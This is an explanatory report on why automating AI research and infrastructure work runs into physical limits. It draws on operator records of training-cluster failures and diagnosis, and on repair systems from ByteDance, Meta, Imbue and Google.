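# Physical-world limits on automating AI research and infrastructure engineering

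## The engineering around a training run and where it needs hands

To train a large AI model, researchers choose experiments and interpret the results, while engineers write code, set up the machines and monitor the training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes roughly this division of work at the company, which makes the Claude models. AI R&D automation means using AI to do this research and engineering, and it has gone furthest in code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives a later figure of 90%, taken from the company's stock-market filing. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code,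 what engineering around training is left, and why?

Code is a poor measure of how much of the work around training is automated, because much of that work never takes the form of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a broader measure, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results for August 2026. Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. This sample probably undercounts jobs that leave no written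 trace, such as reseating a loose connector or settling a problem with a colleague in person.

Such jobs can matter even if they fill few hours. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. The company has already seen this in code review, where people became the bottleneck as Claude's output grew. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic, with Claude writing a large majority of its merged code, did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These figures don't show that hardware or coordination holds back the rest, so finding out requires looking at the work itself.

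### What a training cluster is

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. A server is one machine in a rack, often holding eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, network switches, a motherboard and many kinds of cable. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's repair software, reports that each of the company's servers contains more than a hundred field-replaceable units, which are parts a technician can swap on site.

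A training cluster consists of thousands of servers wired together to train one model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version used 16,384 accelerators for 54 days. At eight accelerators per server, that is 2,048 servers. Many of a cluster's links run over optical fibre, and each fibre connects to its network port through an optical transceiver, a small plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. Newly installed hardware first goes through commissioning, in which engineers and technicians test it and fix problems until it is ready for use.

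These machines train synchronously. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data or of the model, the accelerators pool their results, and all of them update the model before the next step begins. One bad cable can therefore leave ten thousand healthy accelerators waiting. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such failures, explains that a step can go no faster than its slowest participant and stops if any participant stops.

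Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, saved copies of the model's state from which training can restart. A crash destroys whatever the cluster has computed since the last checkpoint. If a cluster of 9,600 accelerators saves one every 30 minutes, an average crash loses 15 minutes of work, or 2,400 accelerator-hours, not counting the time it takes to find the fault. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step, in the servers' own memory and on their disks, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Engineers usually measure reliability by effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 accelerators, which still means losing nearly three days.

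People working remotely learn about the cluster mostly from telemetry, the measurements and logs that machines send out automatically, such as temperatures, fan speeds, lost network packets and error messages. A remote engineer works from the same telemetry as an AI agent, an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. How much the agent can see and do depends on its tool access, the software interfaces and permissions that its operators give it.

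### One fault, from alarm to repair

In this invented example, a training run uses 1,200 servers, with a handful of spares standing by. The technical steps follow the practices that Wan and colleagues describe at ByteDance and Wen and colleagues describe at Google.

A training run stalls at 2:10 a.m. because one server has stopped responding and all the others are waiting for it. No error message appears. The communication software might wait half an hour or more before giving up, but monitoring software detects that traffic between the servers has stopped and raises an alarm after ten minutes.

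Software now has to find where the fault is. ByteDance's system takes a snapshot of what each training process was doing when the run stalled and groups similar ones. Most healthy processes look alike, so the outliers point to the fault. The system then removes every suspect machine at once. In one case that Wan and colleagues recount, it removed six servers, and engineers learned only after several days of background stress tests that two of them had defective processing cores. Root-cause analysis, which means tracing a symptom back to the part, code or setting that caused it, can wait until the run is moving again. In the invented case, the outliers are all on one server, and the software removes it.

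A spare machine replaces the failed one, and the run resumes from its last checkpoint. ByteDance's spares have already passed health checks and loaded the training software, and they stay in a low-power state until needed. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps in the spare without ending the job, but its tests used at most 512 accelerators, a small fraction of a frontier cluster.

Nothing described so far has required anyone to touch a machine or be awake, which is fairly new. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, released in 2022, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run manually at least 35 times in two months, according to a teaching chapter, *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. Even then, software also restarted the run automatically an estimated 70 or more times.

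The removed server still has a fault. Hours of tests show a weak link between one accelerator and the network, which could be caused by a cable, a port, the transceiver or the board behind them. The repair plan starts with the simplest action, reseating, which means taking a part or cable out and plugging it back in. A technician walks to the rack, reseats the transceiver and starts the tests again. Wen and colleagues note that reseating fixes many faults, but it doesn't fix this one, so the next step is a swap.

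At this point the repair depends on more than technical work. The last transceiver of the right type is reserved for another team's cluster. The technician calls someone on that team, who agrees to lend it and mentions that contractors were working on the cables in that row the day before. The new transceiver fixes the fault, and the server passes its tests and joins the spares. A week later the supplier questions the warranty claim because the returned transceiver works on its test bench, and an engineer has to persuade the supplier to accept the claim. If several rounds of repair had failed, expert technicians would have diagnosed the fault by hand.

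| Step | What it needs | Time, where a source gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the stall and raising the alarm | Software | About a minute with a clear error message; ten minutes or more for a silent stall (Wan and colleagues) |
| Finding and removing the suspect server | Software; agreement between people if a colleague's code may be to blame | 2 to 15 minutes for clear faults; over an hour and a half for one stall that engineers diagnosed by hand (Wan and colleagues) |
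| Bringing in a spare and restarting | Software | Under 40 seconds on up to 512 accelerators (Xie and colleagues); often over ten minutes at around 10,000 without prepared spares (Wan and colleagues) |
| Testing the removed server | Software | Many hours (Wen and colleagues) |
| Reseating or swapping the part | A body on site | |
| Borrowing the part and settling the warranty claim | Agreement between people | |
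| Retesting the server and returning it to the spares | Software, unless the tests send the technician back | Many hours again (Wen and colleagues) |

The technician's visit did not delay the run, because spare servers had taken it off the critical path, the chain of steps whose delays lengthen the whole project. ByteDance treats server failures as independent, estimates the chance that a given server fails on a given day, and uses the binomial distribution to find how many spares would cover 99% of cases. If that chance were one in a thousand, 1,200 servers would average 1.2 failures a day, and four spares would be enough on 99 days out of 100, provided someone kept replenishing them. If all repairs stopped, the four spares would last three or four days on average, and after that each failure would halt the run or force it to continue on fewer servers. Spares can't protect commissioning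 in this way, because a server can't replace another until it has passed its tests.

### Three limits that look like one

Software's lack of hands explains why a technician had to do the reseating, but not why the tests left four suspects or why the loan of a transceiver required a phone call.

An AI agent that knew for certain which transceiver had failed, and had full authority to replace it, still could not do so without hands. Better reasoning can reduce the number of repair visits by getting the diagnosis right the first time, but someone still has to replace the part. Software can choose the repair and leave the technician to carry it out, as already happens in Google's repair cycle. The technician becomes unnecessary only if something else, such as a robot, can handle the part, or if the operator can avoid the need to handle it.

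Even an agent with hands would have incomplete information about a machine's physical state. The same symptom can have different causes. Over one month of large training jobs at ByteDance, engineers traced 62 cases of illegal memory access, a common type of crash, and found that 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from users' own code. Stalled runs more often came from infrastructure problems, in 21 of 26 cases. A repair does not always reveal the cause. Wen and colleagues point out that if a technician reseats several parts together and the server recovers, it is hard to tell which part was faulty, and that technicians sometimes record the wrong action.

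An agent may struggle to diagnose a fault because it lacks sensors or access. Telemetry may show a weak signal but not the dust on the end of a fibre, which a technician could see with an inspection scope. An agent that can read the logs but has no permission to run a stress test will know less than one that can do both. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and finished in about two hours what would normally have taken two to three days. The case suggests that access can matter a great deal, though Anthropic picked the example and the fault lay entirely in software, where an agent with access can both see the cause and change it.

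People on site can also lack the information they need to diagnose a fault. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong numbers without an error message. In synchronous training, a wrong number from one server enters the pooled update and spreads to all the other servers, which hides its source. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one such fault, and nobody could have found them by looking at the rack. Not every hard diagnosis is therefore evidence that AI needs a body.

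The phone call is an example of informal coordination, getting work done through unplanned talk, favours and shared context instead of written procedures. An agent with perfect sensors and a capable robot could still fail to learn about the contractors in the row, because nobody had written it down. Much of what a technician brings to such a conversation is tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, such as which colleague can release a part in the middle of the night. One Anthropic employee recalls work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which each request for help left a little debt and a little mutual awareness. The employee says Claude now does many of those favours faster and leaves no debt. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that AI removes some of the need for informal help. The help that remains still depends on ties that an AI agent may not have.

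How much this limits AI depends partly on the organisation. The OPT-175B team kept a 114-page logbook of why they had restarted a run or changed a setting, since the automatic plots could not explain that. An agent with access to such a logbook would start with much of what the team knew, but it would start with very little at a company where the same facts pass by word of mouth. An operator could also handle every request for a part through a ticket that an agent can file. Even then, someone must have the authority to lend another team's part, and people must be willing to act on the software's recommendations. Wen and colleagues warn that prescribing repairs with no precedent risks losing technicians' trust.

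### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all of these limits. Operators' records can show how often hardware fails and how long installation and repair take, but most describe what people did, not what an AI agent could have done in their place. Diagnosis systems in use can show how much of the decision about what to repair is now made by software. Controlled tests, in which researchers know the right answer in advance, can establish whether an agent finds a fault and whether it reasons soundly about physical objects. These tests usually leave out the colleagues and the gaps in context that an agent would encounter on the job, so studying those requires trials on real work.

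Engineering designs for remote access, or for clusters that keep running around a broken part, help show how many visits to the rack an operator can avoid. Robot trials can show which of the remaining visits a machine could make, and how reliably. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Those scores are judgements, useful mainly where nobody has measured anything. Of these sources, only economic models can estimate how much AI research as a whole would slow down if people still had to do a given share of the work.

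## What operators' records show about installing and running clusters

People have to do physical work on a new cluster before it can train anything, and Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes that stage in unusual detail. Imbue, a small AI company, published the account in 2024 after setting up 511 servers with 4,088 accelerators, working with Dell, which made the servers, and Voltage Park, its data-centre partner. The hardware is no longer new, but the account records which faults people fixed from a keyboard and which they had to fix at the rack.

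### Getting new servers to work

Engineers did much of the early work remotely. Each server had a small management processor on a separate network, which let them switch it on, change its settings and install an operating system. Without that network they would have had to carry a keyboard, a monitor and a USB drive from server to server.

About 10% of the machines, or roughly 50, then failed to boot, mostly for physical reasons. Some had unconnected or miswired network cables. Others had broken power supplies, bad drives, missing internal wires or accelerators that the machine could not detect. Imbue's engineers automated checks for these faults, passed some machines back to Dell for testing and filed tickets for the data-centre staff.

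Many servers that did boot could not handle real training work. Reseating the accelerators fixed most of their errors, but someone had to slide a 200-pound server out of the rack, remove the cables over the accelerators, take the accelerators out, put them back, reconnect everything and return the server to the rack. About a quarter of the servers also needed their internal cables reseated. Imbue blames the position of those fragile cables, which anyone working on the accelerators could easily knock loose. One repair could therefore cause the next fault, and a clumsy robot would have the same problem.

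Other faults looked physical but had software remedies. Some drives locked up the whole machine when a program accessed them, and some servers misread their temperature and ran their fans at full speed. Dell and Imbue dealt with these faults by changing drivers or firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

The network's management software could not find any of the 320 switches, although all of them had power and cables. Engineers checked the wiring list and found a design error that split the top level of the network into eight separate networks. An AI agent with the same list might have spotted this, but people still had to move the cables. Almost every switch port then began to report high temperatures, some above 70°C, before the network had carried any data. Gaps between the switches were letting hot air flow back to the front of the rack. Telemetry produced thousands of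 temperature alerts but did not show the gaps. A person at the rack could see them, while a remote engineer or agent would have needed a photograph or an accurate rack plan. This is one of the few recorded cases in which being on site plausibly helped with the diagnosis as well as the repair.

Many links failed only under load. Imbue's engineers wrote a test that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once, and they disabled the ports that failed. Data-centre staff cleaned and reseated the faulty connections, but some repairs had to wait for replacement transceivers.

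The engineers kept training on 100 to 200 servers while others awaited repair, so the backlog reduced their capacity but didn't stop work altogether. That was a reasonable compromise for a company running experiments. A laboratory that needs every server for one very large run has less room to work around broken ones.

After installation, Imbue expected about 3% of machines to break each week, or about 15 of its 511, though a few machines failed repeatedly and accounted for much of the trouble. Too few people were available to make constant repairs by hand, so the engineers automated what they could. Their scripts read the network's event log, disabled failing links, filed maintenance tickets and turned the links back on once someone had done the maintenance. The engineers also found it useful to keep 10–20% more machines than a run required.

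Imbue calls its 10% boot-failure rate typical of large clusters, but it is one company's figure for one generation of hardware. Newly released hardware may fail more often. Rabinovitsj writes of Meta in *Resilient AI*, an undated slide deck, that "we were early adopters and saw more early failures". Later accounts come from SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers, who keep large computer systems running. In *Challenges of Making Large AI Clusters Reliable*, Looney and Christeas (2025) contrast AI clusters with ordinary data centres, where engineers treat servers as interchangeable and replace one that malfunctions. Both speakers work at Crusoe, which builds AI clusters.

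Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, draw on two years of managing accelerators for NVIDIA on large cloud providers' machines. They point out that at 10,000 accelerators even a 0.01% failure rate means a failure every day, and they describe uneven hardware and hidden states in the underlying machines as the real difficulties. A customer who rents servers can't inspect what the cloud provider does not expose, and neither could an AI agent working for that customer. Being able to handle hardware would not help the agent, because the customer has no right to open the machine.

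### Whether there are enough technicians

If AI can't do the physical work, the pace of that work depends partly on how many people can. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 December that employers had advertised half of US data-centre technician jobs for more than a month. Three months earlier, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) covered similar findings from Kelly Services, a staffing firm, which suggested recruiting from telecommunications and electricity-grid operations. Kelly Services has an interest in employers taking the shortage seriously, but the two reports agree.

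Hiring may not replace everything that experienced staff know. Almost a quarter of data-centre staff could retire over the next decade, according to Cawley's (2026) opinion piece *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*, which is about the tacit knowledge they would take with them. An AI agent might help by recording what people know before they leave, but it would have to get them to explain things they have never had to put into words.

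Operators who have had a vacancy open for a month can raise pay, bring in contractors, ask existing staff to work more or tolerate a longer repair queue, so the vacancy alone does not prove that broken servers wait longer for repair. None of these figures connects unfilled jobs to lost training time. Reports about the building trades concern an earlier stage, the construction of data centres. *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) quotes Google's data-centre lead on the "hundreds of thousands" of open skilled-trade jobs in the United States. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reports that such shortages could slow construction. A shortage of electricians can delay a cluster by months before the first server arrives, however well software runs the machines afterwards.

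### What interrupts a running cluster

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight accelerators per server, that is about nine a day, or one every two and a half hours. Even so, effective training time stayed between 95% and 97%.

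Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The accelerators' high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, followed by devices attached to PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, at 18.0%. Timeouts in the software that lets accelerators communicate accounted for 9.0%, and faulty computation in the accelerators accounted for 7.4%. Switches and cables caused only 5.3%, although cabling had given Imbue a lot of trouble during installation.

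The 78% figure does not show how many interruptions needed a technician. A growing number of storage-drive failures came from a firmware bug that made the drives read-only, and engineers usually cleared operating-system kernel faults by rebooting the server. Categories that plainly name a hardware fault total about 65%, so the 78% must also include some that are less clearly hardware, such as reboots or host maintenance. Salpekar and colleagues do not say how many interruptions ended with someone replacing a part.

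Older figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 need the same care. Wan and colleagues cite Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on about 16,000 accelerators. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of training failures on a large cloud platform, cites 466 failures over the run's 54 days, which is the same rate. But Meta's 466 interruptions included 47 planned ones, for purposes such as firmware updates and changes to the training, and software bugs caused some of the rest. Without the planned stops, there were about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If Meta counted in the same way both times, the rate had fallen by roughly 40% by the time of the newer record. Salpekar and colleagues say that faulty accelerator computation used to be the top cause, and credit its decline to work on specific faults and to removing misbehaving accelerators aggressively. Operators can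 therefore reduce the need for physical work by learning from each generation of failures.

ByteDance's record covers far more jobs. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. They sorted them mainly by symptom:

| Type of incident | Share | Typical signs | Time to detect and locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | about 72% | An error message or exit code | About a minute to detect, then 2 to 15 minutes to locate |
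| Implicit failure | about 11% | A stall, a slowdown or invalid numbers | Often much longer; one stall took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand |
| Manual restart | 17.3% | Engineers stop the job to change its code or data | None, because the stop is deliberate |

Engineers manually restarted jobs to speed up the code, try new settings or correct the course of training, so many of these interruptions reflect ordinary research decisions rather than failures. Half of the explicit failures were CUDA errors, which come from NVIDIA's software for running programs on accelerators and can start in the hardware or the code. Overloaded processors, exhausted memory and full disks made up another 26% of all incidents, and clearing a full disk does not require a technician. Accelerator memory errors, unavailable accelerators and disk faults together made up less than 1%.

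ByteDance listed symptoms across jobs of many sizes, while Meta mostly listed causes in one enormous job, so the figures don't show that ByteDance's hardware is a hundred times better than Meta's. Job size matters because a small job can fail in its first minute over a typing mistake, whereas a long run on thousands of accelerators has usually got past such mistakes and runs until something breaks.

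A small share of jobs can account for a much larger share of accelerator time. *Understanding the Workload Characteristics of Large Language Model Development* (Hu, Sun and Zhang, 2024) covers six months of jobs from 2023 on 4,704 accelerators at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Infrastructure problems caused 11% of the job failures but accounted for more than 82% of the accelerator time that failed jobs had used. One common programming error ended 620 jobs, which had used 18 accelerators on average and lasted less than a minute. Faults in the links between accelerators ended only 54 jobs, but those had used 800 accelerators on average and had run for more than 14 hours. In the 11 months of data that Meta published in 2024 on its research clusters, jobs on 4,000 accelerators were less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the accelerator resources.

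Hu and colleagues also report that faults became much less frequent after the team improved the server room's cooling. Training certain models had raised the room's temperature by about 5°C, and many of the faults occurred in July 2023, then the hottest month on record. They suggest heat only as a possible cause, but the case illustrates how one improvement to a building can prevent many repairs to individual servers.

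Operators also choose what to release. Jiang and colleagues name hardware as the most common root cause on their platform but withhold the percentages on privacy grounds. Several of these papers introduce a recovery system the operator built, so the operator has a reason to feature runs that went well. Operators also have less reason to write about a cluster that was down for weeks.

### Removing machines before finding the cause

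ByteDance's system monitors for warning signs and leaves root-cause analysis until training is running again. It can detect a lost or overheating accelerator within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30, whereas waiting for the training software to time out takes about ten minutes. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, the system immediately removes it and restarts the job on a spare.

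When the evidence is less clear, the system that Wan and colleagues describe works through a series of guesses that are easy to test. It first pauses training and tests the hardware. If every test passes, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts training. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes, and the teams that wrote them look for the error while training continues on the older version.

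If a fault persists after all this, it may be silent data corruption, and the system looks for the faulty server by elimination. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is producing wrong results. The system splits them into six groups of four consecutive servers and runs a smaller version of the job on each group. The group containing servers 12 to 15 fails. The system then regroups the servers by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only server 13 is in both failing groups. Imbue's engineers had used the same method on 48 machines, first in six groups of eight and then in eight groups of six. ByteDance runs it as part of its automated routine.

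Across 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 accelerators, the system needed the elimination test for only 1.2% of failures. Removing machines after the real-time checks resolved 32.5%, retrying resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. More than a fifth of the failures therefore went away without a repair, which is another reason not to treat a count of interruptions as a count of repairs.

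After a stall, removing every suspect server from a job on 9,600 accelerators can mean removing eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept leaving the other six or seven idle until they pass tests, because the job restarts sooner. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, used for testing, raised false alarms and once changed an accelerator frequency setting, which slowed training.

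Over one three-month run on 9,600 accelerators, the system handled 175 incidents, and in 143 of them it removed machines and restarted the job. About 11 times a week, then, someone or something had to work out whether the removed machines were really broken. The other 32 incidents involved code. The system applies non-urgent updates when the next failure stops the run, or after 24 hours by default if nothing fails first.

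### Restarting one replica instead of the whole cluster

Restarting a whole job takes much longer on larger clusters. Before the job can resume, the system must find replacement accelerators, which can take up to five minutes if none are on standby. It must then reconnect all the others. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several more minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Even after considerable work to shorten it, a full restart at 100,000 accelerators takes up to ten minutes, not including any physical repair.

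Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that size. Scaling up the failure rate recorded for 32,000 accelerators in proportion would give a failure only about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues take the 18-minute figure from Meta's production data and do not explain the difference. If the whole cluster stops for ten minutes out of every 18, effective training time falls to 8/18, or 44%.

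Meta limits the effect of server failures by dividing the cluster into replicas, each training a complete copy of the model on different data. In the full-scale test, 12 replicas of 8,192 accelerators each ran across four buildings. After every step, the replicas pool their gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the model. If a server fails, only its replica goes offline, and the other 11 keep training.

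The failed replica restarts on a replacement server and copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica while the others work on the next step. The returning replica contributes a gradient of zero for that step, receives the pooled result and ends up with the same model as the rest. The others rarely have to wait for it to catch up.

The benefit over an 18-minute cycle is easy to work out:

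| | Whole cluster restarts | One replica restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Time with all training stopped | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time with 11 of the 12 replicas training | 0 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time with all 12 replicas training | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Effective training time | 8/18 = 44% | (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80% |

The affected replica still needs ten minutes to recover in either case. What changes is how long everyone else waits for it.

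The 80% figure is an estimate based on one short test with 98,000 accelerators, in which engineers deliberately shut down a replica. Training stopped for about three minutes when the replica went down, and another 100 seconds were lost when it came back. Salpekar and colleagues put the total at about three minutes, which fits the measurements only if their fixes for two problems found during the test save 90 seconds. They had not yet rerun the test to confirm that saving. With the measured times, the same calculation gives about 72%, still far above 44%.

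Another concern was that training with a changing number of replicas would produce a worse model. In experiments on 256 accelerators, engineers repeatedly removed up to three replicas at once and saw some fluctuation but no clear difference in the end. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure the result holds at full scale, where almost nobody can afford repeated experiments.

This design makes failures less disruptive but not less frequent. One failure every 18 minutes adds up to 80 a day. Many may need only a reboot, but the rest leave broken servers for technicians to repair or replace.

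### The faults that took people hours

Meta has also automated the search for the server that has caused a stall. Every 5 to 20 seconds, its tool collects data on which accelerators are waiting for which others. It traces these waits to the operation blocking the job, then to the accelerator that never joined that operation or joined but made no progress. When a job slows without stopping, the tool looks for the accelerator that spends the least time in shared operations. That accelerator tends to arrive last, so it is probably holding up the others.

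Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 stalls. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the others. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 accelerators. However, the accuracy test used jobs with only hundreds of accelerators and known, deliberately introduced faults, which can be simpler than real ones.

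Numerical faults, including invalid results (labelled "not a number") and silent data corruption, were much harder for Meta to trace. They caused only 37 of the 678 interruptions, but investigations lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the parameters' position in the model to identify the server that had been calculating them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

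All 37 interruptions came from seven servers. Fixing or removing those servers earlier could have prevented many of the later interruptions, so slow diagnosis led to more interruptions as well as taking up engineers' time. Meta has since built a tool that repeats the same training calculation on a server and compares the results. A healthy server should produce identical results every time, so enough repetitions will eventually reveal one with an occasional fault.

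At ByteDance, the fault that took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate appeared only with certain types of data, and even then not every time. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent data corruption in their clusters. In two large production jobs, the system took an average of 71 minutes to resume training after invalid numbers appeared, compared with 93 seconds after a CUDA error.

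To trace these numerical faults, engineers compared outputs, ran tests and reasoned about which server had done each calculation. They could do all of this from a desk. An AI agent with the same tool access could attempt every step except replacing the faulty part.

The L4 study found much the same in a wider range of failures. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 428 failure reports from May 2023 to April 2024, for jobs that used an average of 941 accelerators. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, and more than a day in about 42% of cases. Engineers had to analyse training logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. Logs alone were enough in 53.9% of all cases, and engineers combined them with other measurements in 36.0%. The logs offered no useful clue in the remaining 10.1%.

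These failures were probably harder than average, because users usually tried to solve a problem themselves before reporting it. Even so, the figures suggest that people spent a great deal of time on work that did not involve touching hardware. The average job produced nearly 17 gigabytes of logs, and only about half of the entries that pointed to the failure were labeled "error". Engineers also had to talk to users and other teams to find the cause. Jiang and colleagues do not divide the 34.7 hours between reading, waiting and talking, so an agent that read all the logs in a minute might save most of that time, or much less if engineers spent most of it waiting for replies.

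Their software, also called L4, automates part of the log reading. It discards log entries that also appear in earlier successful jobs, then looks for servers whose logs differ from those of other servers and for training steps that differ from earlier ones. In tests on 100 of the failed jobs, it flagged 98.2% of the relevant entries, and 78.6% of the entries it flagged were relevant. For hardware faults, it ranked the faulty server first in 65.8% of cases and among the top eight in 91.2%.

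The platform has used L4 since June 2024. When a job on 4,096 accelerators failed after 20 hours, L4 searched 71 gigabytes of logs and flagged eight servers as suspicious. Engineers checked them, found a faulty accelerator in one and replaced that server. The other seven had reported errors only because they were communicating with it.

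## Deployed diagnosis systems that tell technicians what to repair

L4 narrowed a failure down to eight servers, but engineers still had to find the faulty accelerator. Google's HardwareDx software automates that next step. It identifies the faulty part in a server that has failed its tests and tells a technician what to do with that part. Google had been running it for six months, in more than 50 clusters, when Wen and colleagues wrote their paper describing it.

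Google automated many diagnoses with written rules before it turned to machine learning. At first, engineers and technicians decided on each repair themselves. As the company added servers, it standardised the actions that technicians could take, and engineers wrote rules for choosing among them. There are now many hundreds of rules, which add points to a "badness" score. An accelerator that runs too hot, for instance, might gain 0.9 points towards a thermal fault. The part and type of fault with the highest total determine the repair. Before HardwareDx arrived, the rules already diagnosed 83% of cases automatically on servers with NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, so software was directing most of the technicians' repairs there.

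### A server as a graph

Rules work poorly when the right repair depends on how the parts connect. Suppose a server with eight accelerators can detect only six. If the missing two share a PCIe chain, the chain is probably at fault, but if they are on different chains, the fault is more likely in the accelerators or the board that holds them.

HardwareDx captures such connections by treating each server as a graph, a set of nodes joined by lines. It works in five steps:

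1. Every replaceable part gets a node, as do smaller components such as ports. The lines between them follow the physical connections.
2. Every test result, sensor reading and error message gets its own node, attached to the part that produced it. Results that belong to no particular part go to a node called "software". Earlier repairs to the same server also go into the graph, which for an H100 server typically has about 1,600 nodes.
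3. Small encoders turn the contents of each node into a list of numbers. A language model handles the text, so that two names for the same fault get similar numbers. This helps when an update renames an error message.
4. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, and learns which neighbours matter most. Other layers let distant nodes exchange information directly, because some fault patterns stretch across eight connections.
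5. The model estimates the probability that each part is faulty and flags any part above 50%.

Each type of part has a fixed repair plan. The plan for a processor is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. HardwareDx checks what technicians have already tried and prescribes the next step until the server passes its tests or the case goes to expert technicians.

The graph can also help when one fault causes another. Some servers had both memory errors and slow PCIe connections, and the old rules prescribed repairs for both. HardwareDx learned to recommend repairing the memory first, because faulty memory modules were slowing the connections. That can save a technician from replacing a part that works.

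Each graph covers only one server. HardwareDx is not designed to trace network faults between servers, which caused much of Imbue's trouble during installation. Wen and colleagues suggest it could be extended to do so.

### Learning from repairs and from experts

The model learns from two kinds of data. The first is a record of past repairs, including 81,015 sequences for H100 servers. In each sequence, a server fails a test, a technician takes some action, and the server is tested again, with these steps repeated until it passes. From these, the model learns which actions technicians usually take in a given situation and how often each one works.

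These data can mislabel which repairs worked. Suppose a server has a bad memory module and a bad cable. The technician replaces the module and the test fails, then replaces the cable and the test passes. The data count the first replacement as a failure, although the server needed it. If the technician had replaced both parts and a healthy fan at the same time, all three replacements would have counted as successes.

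Google therefore also uses a second, smaller dataset, in which experts review a case's history and mark the parts that technicians should have touched. This dataset has 6,780 cases for H100 servers. The model component that finds faults in live use learns only from these expert labels.

Google is also testing a mode that needs no labels and chooses repairs directly from past repair sequences. Suppose it estimates that reseating a cable gives a 55% chance of passing the next test, swapping the cable 70% and swapping the board 80%. If technicians almost never swap the board in that situation, the software rules that out and recommends the cable swap. This filter matters because the model can badly overestimate the chance that an action will work if the action is rare in its data, and a bad instruction, such as swapping a high-voltage part without turning off the power, could damage the hardware.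 In a simulation on 941 past repairs, this mode recommended the actions that finally fixed the server in 63% of cases, compared with 56% for Google's existing system.

Wen and colleagues report precision and recall above 95% for the mode in live use. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty parts that the software flags. A part counted as faulty if an expert marked it so after reading the records and the repair guidelines. The scores therefore show that HardwareDx closely matches expert judgement, but an expert working from records can also be wrong about which part broke.

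HardwareDx also depends heavily on engineers, who have already done much of the diagnosis by designing tests that detect each fault electronically. They define about 400 symptoms for each hardware platform, such as an accelerator clock running below its limit. On H100 servers, the model did as well with these symptoms alone as with all 13 types of input. On one platform using Google's TPUs, removing the symptoms cut the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) from 0.97 to 0.35.

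### The trial in live data centres

Google compared HardwareDx with Google's rules by randomly assigning each server to one or the other. Half of the H100 servers and a fifth of the servers on a new TPU platform used HardwareDx.

| | H100 servers | TPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs analysed | 225 | 2,567 |
| Reduction in average downtime | 18.3% (standard error 7.6 points) | 16.1% (standard error 2.6 points) |
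| Reduction in quality-assurance time | 28.3% (standard error 10.7 points) | 25.1% (standard error 2.5 points) |
| Cases diagnosed automatically | 93.9%, up from 83.1% | 82.8%, up from 72.9% |

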